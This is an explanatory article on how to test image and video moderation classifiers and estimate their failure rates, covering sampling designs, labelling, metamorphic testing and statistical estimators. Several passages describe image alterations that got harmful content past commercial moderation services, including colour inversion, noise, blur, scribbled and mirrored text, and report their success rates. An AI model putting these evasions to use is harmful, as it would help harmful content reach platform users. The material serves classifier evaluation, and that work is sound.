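# Targeted and random test inputs for finding failures in image and video moderation classifiers

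## What is being tested, and the two ways to choose test inputs

Online platforms receive more images and videos than people can look at, and some of them break the rules, such as pornography, graphic violence and pictures that encourage self-harm. Platforms use moderation classifiers to do the first sorting. These are machine-learning models that score an image or video against a content policy and block or flag it when the score passes a threshold. They sometimes stop harmless images and videos and let harmful ones through, and anyone who runs, buys or regulates a classifier will want to know how often that happens and with what kind of content.

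A person usually has to look at each test input and say what the right answer is, so a tester may be able to check only a few thousand images out of many millions. This makes the choice of images important. The tester can draw them at random or pick ones the classifier will probably get wrong. Both methods produce a count of mistakes and a percentage, but the percentages mean different things.

### From an image to a verdict

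A moderation classifier takes an image and returns a score for each kind of harm it covers. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists a typical output, which includes a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category and an overall verdict of flagged or not flagged. In its developer guide, *Moderation*, OpenAI recommends using the overall verdict for a first pass and the category scores for finer decisions, such as which items go to a human reviewer.

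Customers can often adjust the threshold that turns a score into a verdict. Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service, attaches a confidence value to labels such as "Graphic Violence" and by default returns only those at 50 percent or above, according to AWS's *API ModerationLabel* reference page. A lower threshold catches more harmful content but also blocks more acceptable content, so AWS's guide *Metrics for evaluating content moderation in Amazon Rekognition* suggests that customers try several values on their own data. For a tester's purposes, two platforms that use the same model at different thresholds therefore have different classifiers.

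Sometimes the tester has to choose the threshold. Google Cloud SafeSearch rates each of five categories on a scale from very unlikely to very likely, rather than giving a percentage. In *Old Tricks, New Models*, Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues (2026) compared the services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google, and needed a safe or unsafe result from each. They counted an image as unsafe for Amazon if the service returned at least one label, and for Google if it rated a relevant category likely or very likely. Another tester could count only "very likely" ratings as unsafe and report a different number of mistakes on the same images.

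The choice of test inputs also depends on which harms the classifier covers. OpenAI's service scores images for sexual content, violence and self-harm, but it covers hate and harassment only in text. A hateful image that contains none of the covered harms is therefore outside the service's stated scope. Alecci and colleagues dropped the unsupported categories from one of their three datasets because they could otherwise have mistaken a gap in coverage for a stable verdict.

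### Three common forms of moderation system

The task-specific image classifier is the oldest of the common designs. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) explain that it usually has a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a small component that uses those numbers to label the image "safe" or "unsafe". They tested five such classifiers and found most of them narrow. NudeNet detects only sexual images. Q16 covers a wide range of harms but leaves out sexual content, so researchers often run the two together and treat an image as unsafe if either one flags it. On the categories they cover, the pair reached an F1 score of 0.665 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses harmful images or flags acceptable ones). Anyone testing a platform that uses both should test them together, because the platform acts on their combined result.

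Commercial moderation services do the same job over the internet. Customers and outside testers cannot see the model, so they can only send images and read the scores, labels or likelihoods that come back. OpenAI says it built its current service on GPT-4o, one of its general-purpose models. Amazon and Google do not publish enough for outsiders to know what theirs run on. General-purpose models that read both images and text can also serve as classifiers when given an instruction, and the instruction is then part of what is being tested. Qu and colleagues got an overall F1 score of 0.61 from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, with a prompt that only asked it to classify the image as safe or unsafe. Two longer prompts that defined the unsafe categories gave 0.68 and 0.71.

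Video systems first select which frames to inspect, a step called frame sampling, because processing every frame takes too much computation. As Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shot-Aware Frame Sampling for Video Understanding*, the model cannot detect a harmful moment that falls between the selected frames. They work mainly at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and report that their sampling method runs in TikTok's moderation pipeline, which handles billions of short videos a week.

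*UNIVID* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second ByteDance system, in which a model captions a video from evenly spaced frames. Other software combines the caption with the title, the on-screen text and some further risk signals. A separate threshold for each policy area then selects the high-risk videos, and a smaller model approves each of these or names the policy it violates. A variant of the smaller model also uses a store of about 100,000 past violations to catch what the smaller model missed. The system replaced more than 1,000 single-policy models. A harmful video can get through because of the frames chosen, the caption, a threshold or the final decision, and a tester who sees only the verdict will not know which.

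### Misses, false alarms, pools, oracles and budgets

A *miss*, or false negative, is harmful content that the classifier lets through. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is acceptable content that it blocks. Yang and colleagues use the industry terms "leakage" and "overkill" for these. In an example from AWS's customer guide, 50 of 10,000 images are harmful. The classifier catches 45 of them and wrongly flags 150 of the 9,950 acceptable images, so there are 5 misses and 150 false alarms.

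The *failure rate* is the share of inputs in a stated population that the classifier misjudges, so it depends on which population is chosen. In the AWS case, the failure rate is 1.55 percent over all the images, 10 percent over the harmful ones and 1.5 percent over the acceptable ones. A vendor who quoted only the 1.55 percent figure to a customer worried about missed harmful images would be hiding the 10 percent figure.

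The *input pool* is the set of images or videos from which the tester draws. For a platform that moderates uploads, AWS suggests a random sample of real uploads, taken for example from a week of traffic. Researchers seldom have such a sample. Qu and colleagues built their pool, UnsafeBench, by using 158 keywords for unsafe content to search one public collection of web images and one of AI-generated images. After they discarded the unusable results, about 40 percent of the remaining 10,146 images were unsafe, whereas AWS describes a platform where 1 percent of content is unsafe as "very skewed". A random sample of UnsafeBench represents only UnsafeBench, so it can't show how often a classifier fails on a platform's uploads.

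An *oracle* is the source of the correct verdict for a test input. It is usually one or more people. In UnsafeBench, two annotators judged every image, and a third joined when they disagreed. An oracle can also be another model. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how a large language model that can read images labels a daily sample of content at Pinterest, after staff have checked its labels against the majority vote of three people. They report a saving of more than tenfold. An oracle can also be a rule. Alecci and colleagues altered images that a service had flagged and counted any change to "safe" as a failure, without asking anyone whether the images were harmful.

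The *budget* is the number of labels, queries or hours that a test may use. Human labels are often the scarcest. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) sets up the problem in the usual way, with a large collection of unlabelled inputs of which a person can label only a tiny fraction. Queries are limited too. Alecci and colleagues sent about 600,000, yet they ran only OpenAI's service, which is free, on all three datasets. They tested Amazon's and Google's services on a single sample of 1,000 pornographic images.

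### Estimating failures and finding them

*Uniform sampling* means drawing test inputs so that every item in the pool has the same chance of being chosen. *Targeted sampling* means choosing or building test inputs because some evidence suggests the classifier will misjudge them. The evidence might be a low confidence score, an unusual-looking image or a user complaint.

The choice between them depends on the purpose of the test. One purpose is to estimate how often the classifier fails. A platform needs that figure to decide whether a model is fit for release, to compare two vendors, or to check whether performance has declined. The other purpose is to find failures so that engineers can fix them. They can use the failing examples to retrain the model or to identify a badly set threshold. Software engineers have long distinguished these two purposes, calling the first operational testing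 and the second debug testing.

One set of inputs is rarely good for both finding failures and estimating how often the classifier fails. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, explain why. A representative sample contains failures in roughly the same proportion as the pool, so if the classifier is good, the sample contains few failures and most of the labelling budget is spent confirming correct verdicts. A set assembled by searching for failures contains many, but it doesn't resemble the pool. The number of failures in it depends on both how bad the classifier is and how well the tester searched, so the count alone can't be used to judge the classifier.

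For customers who cannot afford to label a full sample, AWS's guide proposes labelling only the images that the service flagged. These labels give precision, the share of flagged images that are actually harmful, but not the false negative rate, because the sample leaves out every harmful image that the service missed. AWS acknowledges this limit but says that customers can still measure recall, the share of harmful content that the classifier catches. That cannot be right, because by the guide's own formula recall is one minus the false negative rate.

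Some methods reduce this conflict. The 2021 paper by Guerriero and colleagues presents one that favours inputs likely to fail, records each input's chance of selection, and then corrects the estimate by weighting. Across five pairings of model and dataset, it found between 5 and 30 times as many failures as existing sampling methods with the same number of tests, and its accuracy estimates were about as precise. Pinterest's daily measurement uses the same idea, with a risk score that influences which items are labelled but never replaces the label. Both methods depend on knowing the chances of selection, which somebody who simply labels the thousand most suspicious images does not have.

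A random sample can become outdated. It represents the uploads from the week it was collected, so if users start posting something new, the classifier may do worse than estimated.

### Picking, altering and generating

People use "targeted" for three different methods. The mildest is picking inputs from an existing pool. The tester ranks the images by some sign that the classifier may get them wrong, then labels from the top. Some researchers distinguish ranking the whole pool from selecting a subset that fits the labelling budget, though *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) notes that cutting off a ranking at a given length turns it into a selection. The same paper warns that selection can leave testing incomplete because it discards inputs that looked unpromising. If the pool holds real uploads, every failure found by picking from it is one the classifier would have made on a real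 user's content.

Testers can also alter existing images. Alecci and colleagues tried seven simple alterations. When they inverted the colours of pornographic images, Amazon's service passed 43.97 percent of those it had initially flagged, compared with 8.11 percent for OpenAI's and 6.29 percent for Google's. These figures are attack success rates, the share of initially blocked inputs that get through after an alteration. Nobody can convert them into a platform's failure rate without knowing how many uploaders invert the colours of their images.

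Testers can also generate new inputs. Zhao and colleagues wanted to test whether a video system detects an image that appears for a fraction of a second, but existing test collections often did not record exactly when such moments occurred. They made 8,000 synthetic videos by joining ordinary clips and inserting an unrelated picture at a known time. No earlier pool contained these videos, although their raw material came from existing datasets, so one could also call this an elaborate kind of altering. Testers who build an input already know what is in it and where, so the oracle takes almost no extra work. The inserted flashes imitate patterns that the researchers had seen in TikTok's moderation data, but the researchers put one in every video, so the set does not reflect how often flashes occur in practice.

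### An example with 1,000 labels

Suppose a tester has a pool of 100,000 images, all of which the classifier should block. The classifier misses 1,000 of them, but the tester does not know that number. Some score marks 10,000 of the images as suspect. The tester can get 1,000 human labels. For each label, an image goes through the classifier and a person checks whether the verdict is right. To keep the arithmetic short, this example ignores that real pools mix harmful and acceptable content, and that a real tester can often see the classifier's verdicts on the whole pool before getting any labels.

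| Part of the pool | Images | Misses | Misses per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 10,000 | 600 | 60 |
| Not suspect | 90,000 | 400 | about 4 |
| Whole pool | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

With uniform sampling, the tester labels 1,000 images, or 1% of the pool, and finds about 10 misses, give or take a few by chance. If the tester instead chooses all 1,000 at random from the suspect images, they cover 10% of that group and include about 60 misses.

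## Deciding what counts as a failure

Whether a classifier missed an image depends on which policy applies, which threshold turns a score into a verdict, who or what supplies the correct verdict, and which images are counted. The example with 1,000 labels assumed that a person could tell by looking at the image. A tester should write down all four choices before drawing any images, because making them after seeing the results can change the number of failures even when the classifier stays the same.

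### The policy and the threshold

Two policies can use the same name for a category and still disagree about a picture. Qu and colleagues took the definitions for UnsafeBench from an OpenAI content policy that counts nudity and anything else meant to arouse as sexual content. Their search terms for the category included suggestive poses and sensual dancing. Google's default policy for ShieldGemma 2, an image moderation model it released in 2025, covers only explicit or graphic sexual acts, with pornography and erotic nudity among the examples. A classifier that allows a picture of a clothed model in a suggestive pose could therefore be wrong under the first policy but right under the second.

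Zeng, Kurniawan and colleagues (2025) faced this mismatch in *ShieldGemma 2* when they tested Google's model on UnsafeBench. They relabelled 603 images from the benchmark's sexual, violence and self-harm categories under Google's policies, with self-harm now under "dangerous content". The number of violating images dropped sharply. So few remained for violence and dangerous content that the team compared the models in those two categories mainly by how often each wrongly flagged acceptable images.

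They also ran LlavaGuard, an open moderation model that takes a written policy as part of its instructions, twice on the relabelled images. It wrongly flagged 87 percent of the acceptable images in the violence category under its original policy and 59.9 percent under Google's. For dangerous content, the figure fell from 72.7 to 31.4 percent. The layout of the instructions also changed, so the policy may not account for the whole drop. Still, a tester who used only the original policy would have blamed the model for many false alarms caused by the wrong policy.

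The tester also has to fix the threshold in advance. Zeng and colleagues reported their own model and one competitor at "optimal thresholds", which raised their model's F1 score only slightly. The gain can be larger elsewhere, and a threshold chosen to maximize the score on the test images will probably do less well on new ones. A test of a live platform should use the platform's own threshold.

### Wrong labels and false failures

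People applying the same policy still disagree about images. Qu and colleagues measured agreement among their three annotators with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. They got 0.47, which counts as moderate agreement. A majority vote gives every disputed image a label, but the image remains ambiguous. The team also had to decide whether a painting of something unsafe is itself unsafe. They called this an open question and judged the content regardless of style. An art-sharing site might decide otherwise, and many of its classifier's "misses" on UnsafeBench would then be correct verdicts.

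Wrong labels mislead testers most when the classifier is accurate. Suppose a classifier misjudges 10 of every 1,000 images, 30 of every 1,000 labels are wrong, and the two kinds of error are unrelated. A tester who compares verdicts with labels will find about 39 disagreements per 1,000 images. In roughly 30 of them, the classifier is right and the label is wrong, so false failures outnumber real ones by about three to one.

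A second reviewer can remove most false failures by rechecking the cases where the classifier and the first reviewer disagree. This takes little work, but it misses failures where both made the same mistake. Shared mistakes are a particular worry when the oracle is another model, although a tester who has measured that model's errors can correct the estimate for them.

Some apparent failures arise because the test items don't clearly violate the policy being tested. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example from chatbots. An earlier study used prompts that were each supposed to break AI companies' usage policies, and reported that chatbots complied with many of them. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with one of the ten prompts about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline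 and two were clearly fine. A high failure rate on such a set is weak evidence that a chatbot is unsafe. Similarly, images that a researcher collects by searching for an alarming keyword may not violate the policy a classifier is meant to enforce.

Testers also have to decide which images to leave out. For UnsafeBench, Qu and colleagues discarded 2,786 of the 12,932 images collected because annotators could not label them as safe or unsafe, for example because they were blurry or contained illegible text. This removed 29 percent of the AI-generated images and 13 percent of those from the web. Leaving them out is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs correct answers, but a platform has to decide about such images too, and a failure rate from UnsafeBench does not cover them.

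### Testing without new labels

Labels become a bigger problem when the tester alters images. Ten altered copies of each of 1,000 images make 10,000 new inputs, and in principle each needs a correct label. Software engineers use the term "oracle problem" for the difficulty of knowing the right output for a test.

Metamorphic testing compares two outputs of the same system. The tester picks an alteration that should not affect the verdict, runs the classifier on the original and the altered copy, and checks that the verdicts match, so nobody has to label the altered copy. If *f* is the classifier's verdict, *x* the original image and *T* the alteration, the requirement is *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*). This requirement is an example of a metamorphic relation, a rule for what should happen to the output when the input changes in a known way.

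Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, used this approach to test moderation software on pictures of abusive, pornographic and spam text. They required each alteration to preserve the meaning, resemble what real users post, and have a clear definition. To find realistic alterations, they had annotators go through 5,000 images from four social networks. The annotators found 240 harmful images that someone had apparently altered to get past moderation. Scribbling over the text was by far the most common method, at 46.3 percent. The team derived 21 alterations from these images, each with the rule that the picture should get the same verdict as the original text.

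The same group built a second tool for images and videos that combine several kinds of content. *Validating Multimedia Content Moderation Software via Semantic Fusion* (2023) starts from a short harmful sentence and replaces part of it with a picture or a spoken word. The relation it uses is that content stays harmful when some of its meaning moves from text to image or sound.

If an altered copy should get the same verdict as the original but doesn't, the classifier must have made a mistake on one of them, though the mismatch doesn't show which. If the classifier wrongly flagged a harmless beach photo and then passed the altered copy, the second verdict is correct, but an automatic count would record a successful evasion. If the classifier misses both the original and the copy, the verdicts match and the test finds nothing. A tester who wants to count misses therefore needs a reliable label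 for the original, which can also be used for all its altered copies.

### When the relation breaks

The method fails if the alteration removes whatever made the image harmful, because a classifier that allows the altered copy is then correct. Heavy blur, for example, can turn a violent photograph into patches of colour. Milder blur may also change the correct classification under some policies, for instance if a news site permits graphic pictures once an editor has obscured the injuries.

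Altering a test image can change its content often enough to matter. Qu and colleagues used an image generator to redraw 40 unsafe photographs in the style of oil paintings, then checked by hand whether the new versions kept the original content. They kept only 17 of the 40 originals for the test. Without the check, they would have counted changes in content as classifier failures.

In the multimedia tests, human reviewers rated a sample of the generated images and videos and judged all but a few harmful. Sometimes the image search had supplied a charming cartoon, which made the result less offensive. Wang and colleagues similarly had twenty people rate 210 of their pictures of text, ten for each alteration, on whether the content was still harmful. The average rating was 4.46 out of 5.

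An average over 21 alterations can hide a bad one, though. Wang and colleagues concede that people find mirrored text hard to read and may have to flip the picture back with editing software. The five commercial services they tested failed on 86 to 100 percent of the mirrored pictures, depending on the service and the type of content. Whether these should count as failures is debatable, but there is a fairly good case for counting them. Of the 240 evasive images from real users, 7.5 percent were mirrored, so some people evidently think the message still gets across.

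### Three rates and their denominators

Published tests of moderation classifiers use several failure percentages that look interchangeable. Each one divides by a different set of inputs.

| Rate | Formula |
|---|---|
| Miss rate | harmful inputs that the classifier lets through ÷ all harmful inputs in the pool |
| Attack success rate | initially blocked inputs that get through after an alteration ÷ all initially blocked inputs |
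| Error finding rate | generated test cases that the classifier misjudges ÷ all generated test cases |

Calculating the miss rate requires a correct label for every input in the pool, or for a random sample of them. The miss rate can mislead without the false alarm rate, which is the number of wrongly blocked inputs divided by the number of acceptable ones. On UnsafeBench's hate category, Qu and colleagues found that GPT-4V missed 14.4 percent of the hateful images while Q16 missed 30.6 percent, but GPT-4V also flagged 42.5 percent of the acceptable images, compared with 16.6 percent for Q16.

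The attack success rate can be calculated without labels, because the classifier's own first verdict determines which inputs are eligible. Alecci and colleagues chose this rule to measure how stable a service's verdicts are, without mixing in disagreements between the service's policy and somebody else's labels. The drawback is that the calculation excludes harmful images that the service missed from the start.

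The error finding rate counts test cases, and one original may produce many of them. It equals the attack success rate if every original was initially blocked and produces exactly one altered copy. Both of Wang and colleagues' tools come close to meeting these conditions because they discard any starting text that the software does not flag. In the multimedia tests, Google's software flagged 74 of 100 pornographic sentences, so the researchers dropped the other 26. Those 26 may well have been misses, but the error finding rate excludes them. Baidu's software flagged 95 of 100, so its rate excludes only five possible misses.

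The name of a metric also doesn't show which failures it counts. Qu and colleagues report results that can be converted into an attack success rate, but their eligible images are those that the classifier judged correctly according to human labels, whether harmful or harmless. Their rate therefore counts harmless images that become blocked as well as harmful ones that get through.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries allowed. Some researchers count an attack as successful if any one of many tries works. If a single try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a study that allowed 392 tries per prompt, where an attack that succeeds 1 percent of the time on a single try would succeed about 98 percent of the time overall. Both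 figures are correct, but comparing one attack's single-try rate with another's 392-try rate doesn't show which attack is better.

### What the audit's 34.66 percent means

The July 2026 audit by Alecci and colleagues shows how much the failure rate can depend on the denominator. The researchers sent OpenAI's service 3,010 unaltered images from UnsafeBench's sexual, violence and self-harm categories. It flagged 704, which became the eligible images. After the researchers inverted the colours, the service passed 34.66 percent of the eligible images, or about 244. Those 244 images are about 8 percent of all 3,010.

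Neither percentage is a miss rate, because the 3,010 images include many that UnsafeBench's annotators labelled safe. By Qu and colleagues' counts, only about 1,274 images in the three categories were labelled unsafe. The service flagged 704 images in total. Even if all 704 were labelled unsafe, it missed about 570 others with that label, so its miss rate on unaltered images was at least about 45 percent by those labels.

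That figure is also uncertain. When Google's team relabelled part of the same collection under its own policies, many of the unsafe images became acceptable, and OpenAI's current policy may also permit many of the 570. Someone would have to relabel the images under that policy to find out. To calculate a miss rate for inverted images, the tester would also need the service's results for inverted copies of the 2,306 images it originally passed, since it might flag some of those copies.

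The calculation is simpler for the audit's sample of 1,000 pornographic images, all of which the service should block. OpenAI's service let through 88 of the original images. Colour inversion changed the verdict on 8.11 percent of the remaining 912, or about 74 images. If the 88 also got through after inversion, the service would miss about 162 of the 1,000 inverted images, so its miss rate would be 16.2 percent, twice the attack success rate of 8.11 percent.

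### Limits on how much an image may change

A tester can add noise or blur in any amount, unlike colour inversion, which is either applied or not. With enough noise or blur, nothing recognisable is left and the classifier should let the image through. In one part of the audit, Alecci and colleagues added Gaussian noise (random variation in the pixel values) to the pornography sample at a series of strengths, with no limit on how much it degraded the images. For every one of the 912 eligible images, at least one strength changed the verdict of OpenAI's service from unsafe to safe.

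This attack success rate of 100 percent is nearly uninformative because it does not separate images that were still plainly pornographic from images that had degraded into static. Each image also had several chances to get past the classifier, and because those chances were not independent, the formula for repeated tries does not apply.

For their main comparison, the researchers used Multi-Scale Structural Similarity (MS-SSIM) to limit how much an altered image could differ from the original. MS-SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and local patterns of two images at several resolutions and combines the results into one score, which is 1 for identical images. The researchers set a minimum score and, for each image and type of alteration, used the strongest version they had tested that still met it. They calculated the attack success rate from those versions alone.

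The limit makes a large difference. Scattered black and white dots, known as salt-and-pepper noise, changed the verdict of OpenAI's service on 99.56 percent of the eligible pornographic images when noise of any strength counted. With a minimum score of 0.6, the rate was 30.37 percent. The limit explains only part of this drop, because the lower rate also comes from counting one version of each image instead of any version.

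A similarity score does not show whether the harmful content is still there. It summarises the whole picture, but the violation may be in a small part of it, such as a cut on an arm or one word on a sign. An alteration that removes that detail can leave the score high. An image can also score poorly and still be obviously pornographic. A limit on the score does make different alterations easier to compare, since it holds them to the same standard of visible damage.

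Alecci and colleagues applied the limit only to alterations with an adjustable strength. Colour inversion had no such check, so the 34.66 percent figure depends on their judgement that people can still recognise the inverted images. That judgement is hard to dispute for pornography but less certain for violence, because inversion turns red blood cyan, and two reviewers might disagree about whether a policy on gore still applies. A tester could test this by showing reviewers a random 50 of the 244 inverted images that got through, without the originals, and asking for a verdict on each.

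## Estimating the failure rate from random and weighted samples

Once the tester has settled the policy, the threshold and the labels, the pool has one true failure rate, which the tester could find exactly by labelling every image. A tester who can label only 1,000 images has to estimate it. The estimate's accuracy depends on how the tester chose the images and, when failures are rare, on how many failures the sample happens to contain.

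### What a uniform sample can show

In a uniform random sample of 1,000 images from a pool of 100,000, every image has the same 1 percent chance of selection, whether or not the classifier misjudges it. The failure rate in the sample is therefore an unbiased estimate of the rate in the pool. The rate in any one sample may be too high or too low, but the average over all the samples the tester might have drawn equals the pool's rate.

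An estimated failure rate applies only to the pool that the tester sampled. Meta publishes the estimated percentage of views on Facebook and Instagram that showed violating content. It samples from parts of the two services that account for more than 90 percent of views and leaves out private conversations, so the figure can't be applied to private messages. Because Meta samples views, a violating picture viewed a million times counts a million times as much as one viewed once. A uniform sample of uploads would count the two pictures equally and could give a very different rate.

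Suppose the tester in the earlier example labels 1,000 random images and finds 10 misses. The estimate is 1 percent. A good default for the range around it is the Wilson interval:

( *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + *z*²/*n* )

Here *p* is the failure rate in the sample, *n* is the number of labels, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 10 misses in 1,000, the interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 percent. If the tester repeated the sampling and labeling many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true rate. The textbook alternative, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 0.4 to 1.6 percent here. It works badly for failure rates near zero, and if the sample contains no failures, the interval shrinks to a single point at zero, even though the classifier may still fail on other inputs.

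The rule of three gives a quick upper limit on the failure rate when a sample contains no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* random images is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a tester who finds no misses in 1,000 images can put the 95 percent upper limit at about 0.3 percent. A higher confidence level needs a numerator larger than 3. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) looked for rare mistakes by language models on simple maths problems and used 99 percent intervals. When a model made no mistakes in a million runs, the upper limit was 0.00053 percent, or 5.3/*n*.

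Meta also publishes only an upper limit when it finds too few violations to estimate a rate. It gives the example of a 0.04 percent limit for terrorist propaganda. To support that limit with a uniform sample, a tester would have to label about 7,500 views without finding a violation.

### Why a 5-point margin is too coarse

Surveys often use a sample of about 385, which is enough to estimate any percentage to within 5 points with 95 percent confidence. That margin is too wide for a failure rate of 1 percent, because it runs from zero to 6 percent. At that rate, a sample of 385 would contain about 4 misses, and about one such sample in 50 would contain none. The Wilson interval for 4 misses runs from 0.4 to 2.6 percent, so a tester who found 4 couldn't distinguish a good classifier from one that fails six times as often.

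For rare failures, it makes more sense to set the margin as a fraction of the failure rate. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, apply this approach to an EU law that requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy. If the acceptable margin is a fraction *r* of the failure rate *p*, the tester needs about 1.96²(1 − *p*)/(*p* *r*²) labels. Estimating a rate of 1 percent to within a fifth of its value, from 0.8 to 1.2 percent, takes about 9,500 labels, and a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 96,000. Both samples would contain roughly 95 failures, because the precision of an estimate of a rare failure rate depends almost entirely on how many failures the tester sees.

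A miss rate is harder to estimate when the pool also contains acceptable content. In AWS's example, a random sample of 1,000 images would include only about 5 harmful ones. If the classifier missed one of the five, the Wilson interval for its miss rate would run from 4 to 62 percent.

Wei and colleagues saw the effect of this imbalance when they ran a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites. The filter classified nearly 95 percent of the comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones. They propose measuring what such a system misses by sampling unevenly from the content it lets through, which requires fewer labels.

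### Sampling unevenly and correcting for it

A tester can spend more labels where failures seem likely and still recover the failure rate of the whole pool. The condition is that every image had a chance of selection above zero and that the tester knows what it was. The tester then weights each result by one divided by that chance, so an image with a 1-in-50 chance stands for 50 images in the pool. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

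failure rate = (1/*N*) Σ *y*<sub>*i*</sub>/*π*<sub>*i*</sub>

The sum runs over the sampled images. *N* is the size of the pool, *y*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if the classifier misjudged image *i* and 0 if it did not, and *π*<sub>*i*</sub> is the image's chance of selection. A failure with a 1-in-50 chance of selection appears in an average of one sample in 50 and counts as 50 failures when it does, so its average count across samples is one.

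The simplest uneven design is stratified sampling. The tester divides the pool into groups, called strata, and samples uniformly within each. The estimate is then the average of the groups' failure rates, weighted by group size:

failure rate = Σ (*N*<sub>*h*</sub>/*N*) × *p*<sub>*h*</sub>

*N*<sub>*h*</sub> is the number of images in group *h*, and *p*<sub>*h*</sub> is the failure rate among the images sampled from it. In the running example, the groups are the suspect images and the others. Suppose the tester finds 17 misses in 284 suspect images and 3 in 716 others. The estimate is 0.1 × 17/284 + 0.9 × 3/716, or 0.98 percent. Dividing the 20 misses by 1,000 labels would give 2 percent, which is twice the true rate.

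Wei and colleagues point out that the classifier whose scores sort content into groups can be inaccurate, or unfair to some users, without biasing the estimate, because a person still labels every sampled item. Poor grouping only increases the number of labels the tester needs.

### Four ways to spend 1,000 labels

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate over repeated samples. For a stratified sample, it is roughly √( Σ (*N*<sub>*h*</sub>/*N*)² *p*<sub>*h*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*h*</sub>)/*n*<sub>*h*</sub> ), where *n*<sub>*h*</sub> is the number of labels in group *h* and *p*<sub>*h*</sub> is now the group's true failure rate. Neyman allocation minimizes the standard error for a fixed total number of labels by setting *n*<sub>*h*</sub> in proportion to *N*<sub>*h*</sub> √(*p*<sub>*h*</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>*h*</sub>)). A group gets more labels if it is larger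 or its results vary more.

With miss rates of 6 percent for the suspect images and about 0.44 percent for the others, the formula gives 2,375 for the suspect group and 5,987 for the rest. Dividing 1,000 labels in that proportion assigns 284 to the suspect group and 716 to the rest.

| Allocation | Suspect images labelled | Other images labelled | Misses found, on average | Standard error, in percentage points |
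|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | about 100 | about 900 | 10 | 0.31 |
| Optimal (Neyman) | 284 | 716 | 20 | 0.26 |
| Even split | 500 | 500 | 32 | 0.29 |
| All suspect | 1,000 | 0 | 60 | no valid estimate |

A uniform sample would need about 1,400 labels to match the precision of the optimal allocation. The optimal allocation still assigns most of its labels to images that look fine, because 400 of the 1,000 misses are scattered among them and a small error in that group's estimated miss rate is multiplied by 90,000 images.

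An even split finds three times as many misses as uniform sampling and gives a slightly better estimate. The tester can raise the split to 600 suspect images and 400 others before the standard error exceeds that of a uniform sample. At that split, the tester finds about 38 misses, which gives engineers nearly four times as many failures to work on as uniform sampling does.

The all-suspect sample finds the most misses, but the tester learns only that the classifier misses about 6 percent of suspect images, or around 600 in the suspect group. The classifier could have got all of the other 90,000 images right or all of them wrong, so the failure rate for the pool could be anything from about 0.6 to 90.6 percent.

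A precise estimate of the failure rate can still miss many of the inputs that cause failures. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave a small language model 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark. With five answers per prompt, 7.50 percent of the answers were unsafe, and 771 prompts had produced at least one unsafe answer. With 150 answers per prompt, the unsafe share was 7.54 percent, but the number of prompts that had produced an unsafe answer rose to 1,554. Nearly all of the extra runs were unnecessary for estimating the overall rate, but stopping at five would have missed about half of these prompts.

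### Choosing the allocation without knowing the answer

Neyman allocation depends on the failure rate in each group, which the tester hasn't measured yet. Wei and colleagues therefore start with a pilot, in which they label a fixed number of items in every group. They use the results to estimate how much each group varies and allocate the remaining labels accordingly. They add one imaginary violation and one imaginary acceptable item to each group's pilot results, so that a group with no violations in its pilot still gets some of the remaining labels.

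In their simulation on the news comments, stratified sampling needed about half as many labels as random sampling with the best settings, and was no better with the worst. Using too many groups wasted labels on the pilots. They also tried the method on six Reddit communities, with eight groups and 50 pilot labels in each. There, the method needed 15 to 42 percent fewer labels than random sampling to estimate the share of violations among the remaining comments to within a fifth of its value. In r/legaladvice, where that share was only 1.5 percent, stratified sampling needed 5,027 labels instead of 7,591.

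Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, 2026) avoid the pilot by using a cheaper model. It answers every question in the pool ten times, and they group the questions by how much its answers vary. They assume that the model under test will be least predictable on the questions where the cheaper model's answers vary most. On four benchmarks, one combining images and text, this saved 22.9 percent of the labels on average. With 70 labels, it cut the average squared error by up to 28 percent compared with uniform sampling.

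The constructed example gives a similar saving of 29 percent, so a tester with a decent but imperfect score might plan on saving a quarter or a third of the labels. This requires extra computation, and *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) acknowledges that research on this problem typically ignores every cost except labelling. A tester who pays a commercial service for each query should also count the cost of scoring the whole pool.

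### Giving each image its own chance

Importance sampling goes further than stratified sampling and lets every image have a different chance of selection. If *q*(*x*) is the chance of drawing image *x* on each draw, the estimate from *n* draws is:

failure rate = (1/*n*) Σ *y*<sub>*i*</sub> × (1/*N*)/*q*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>)

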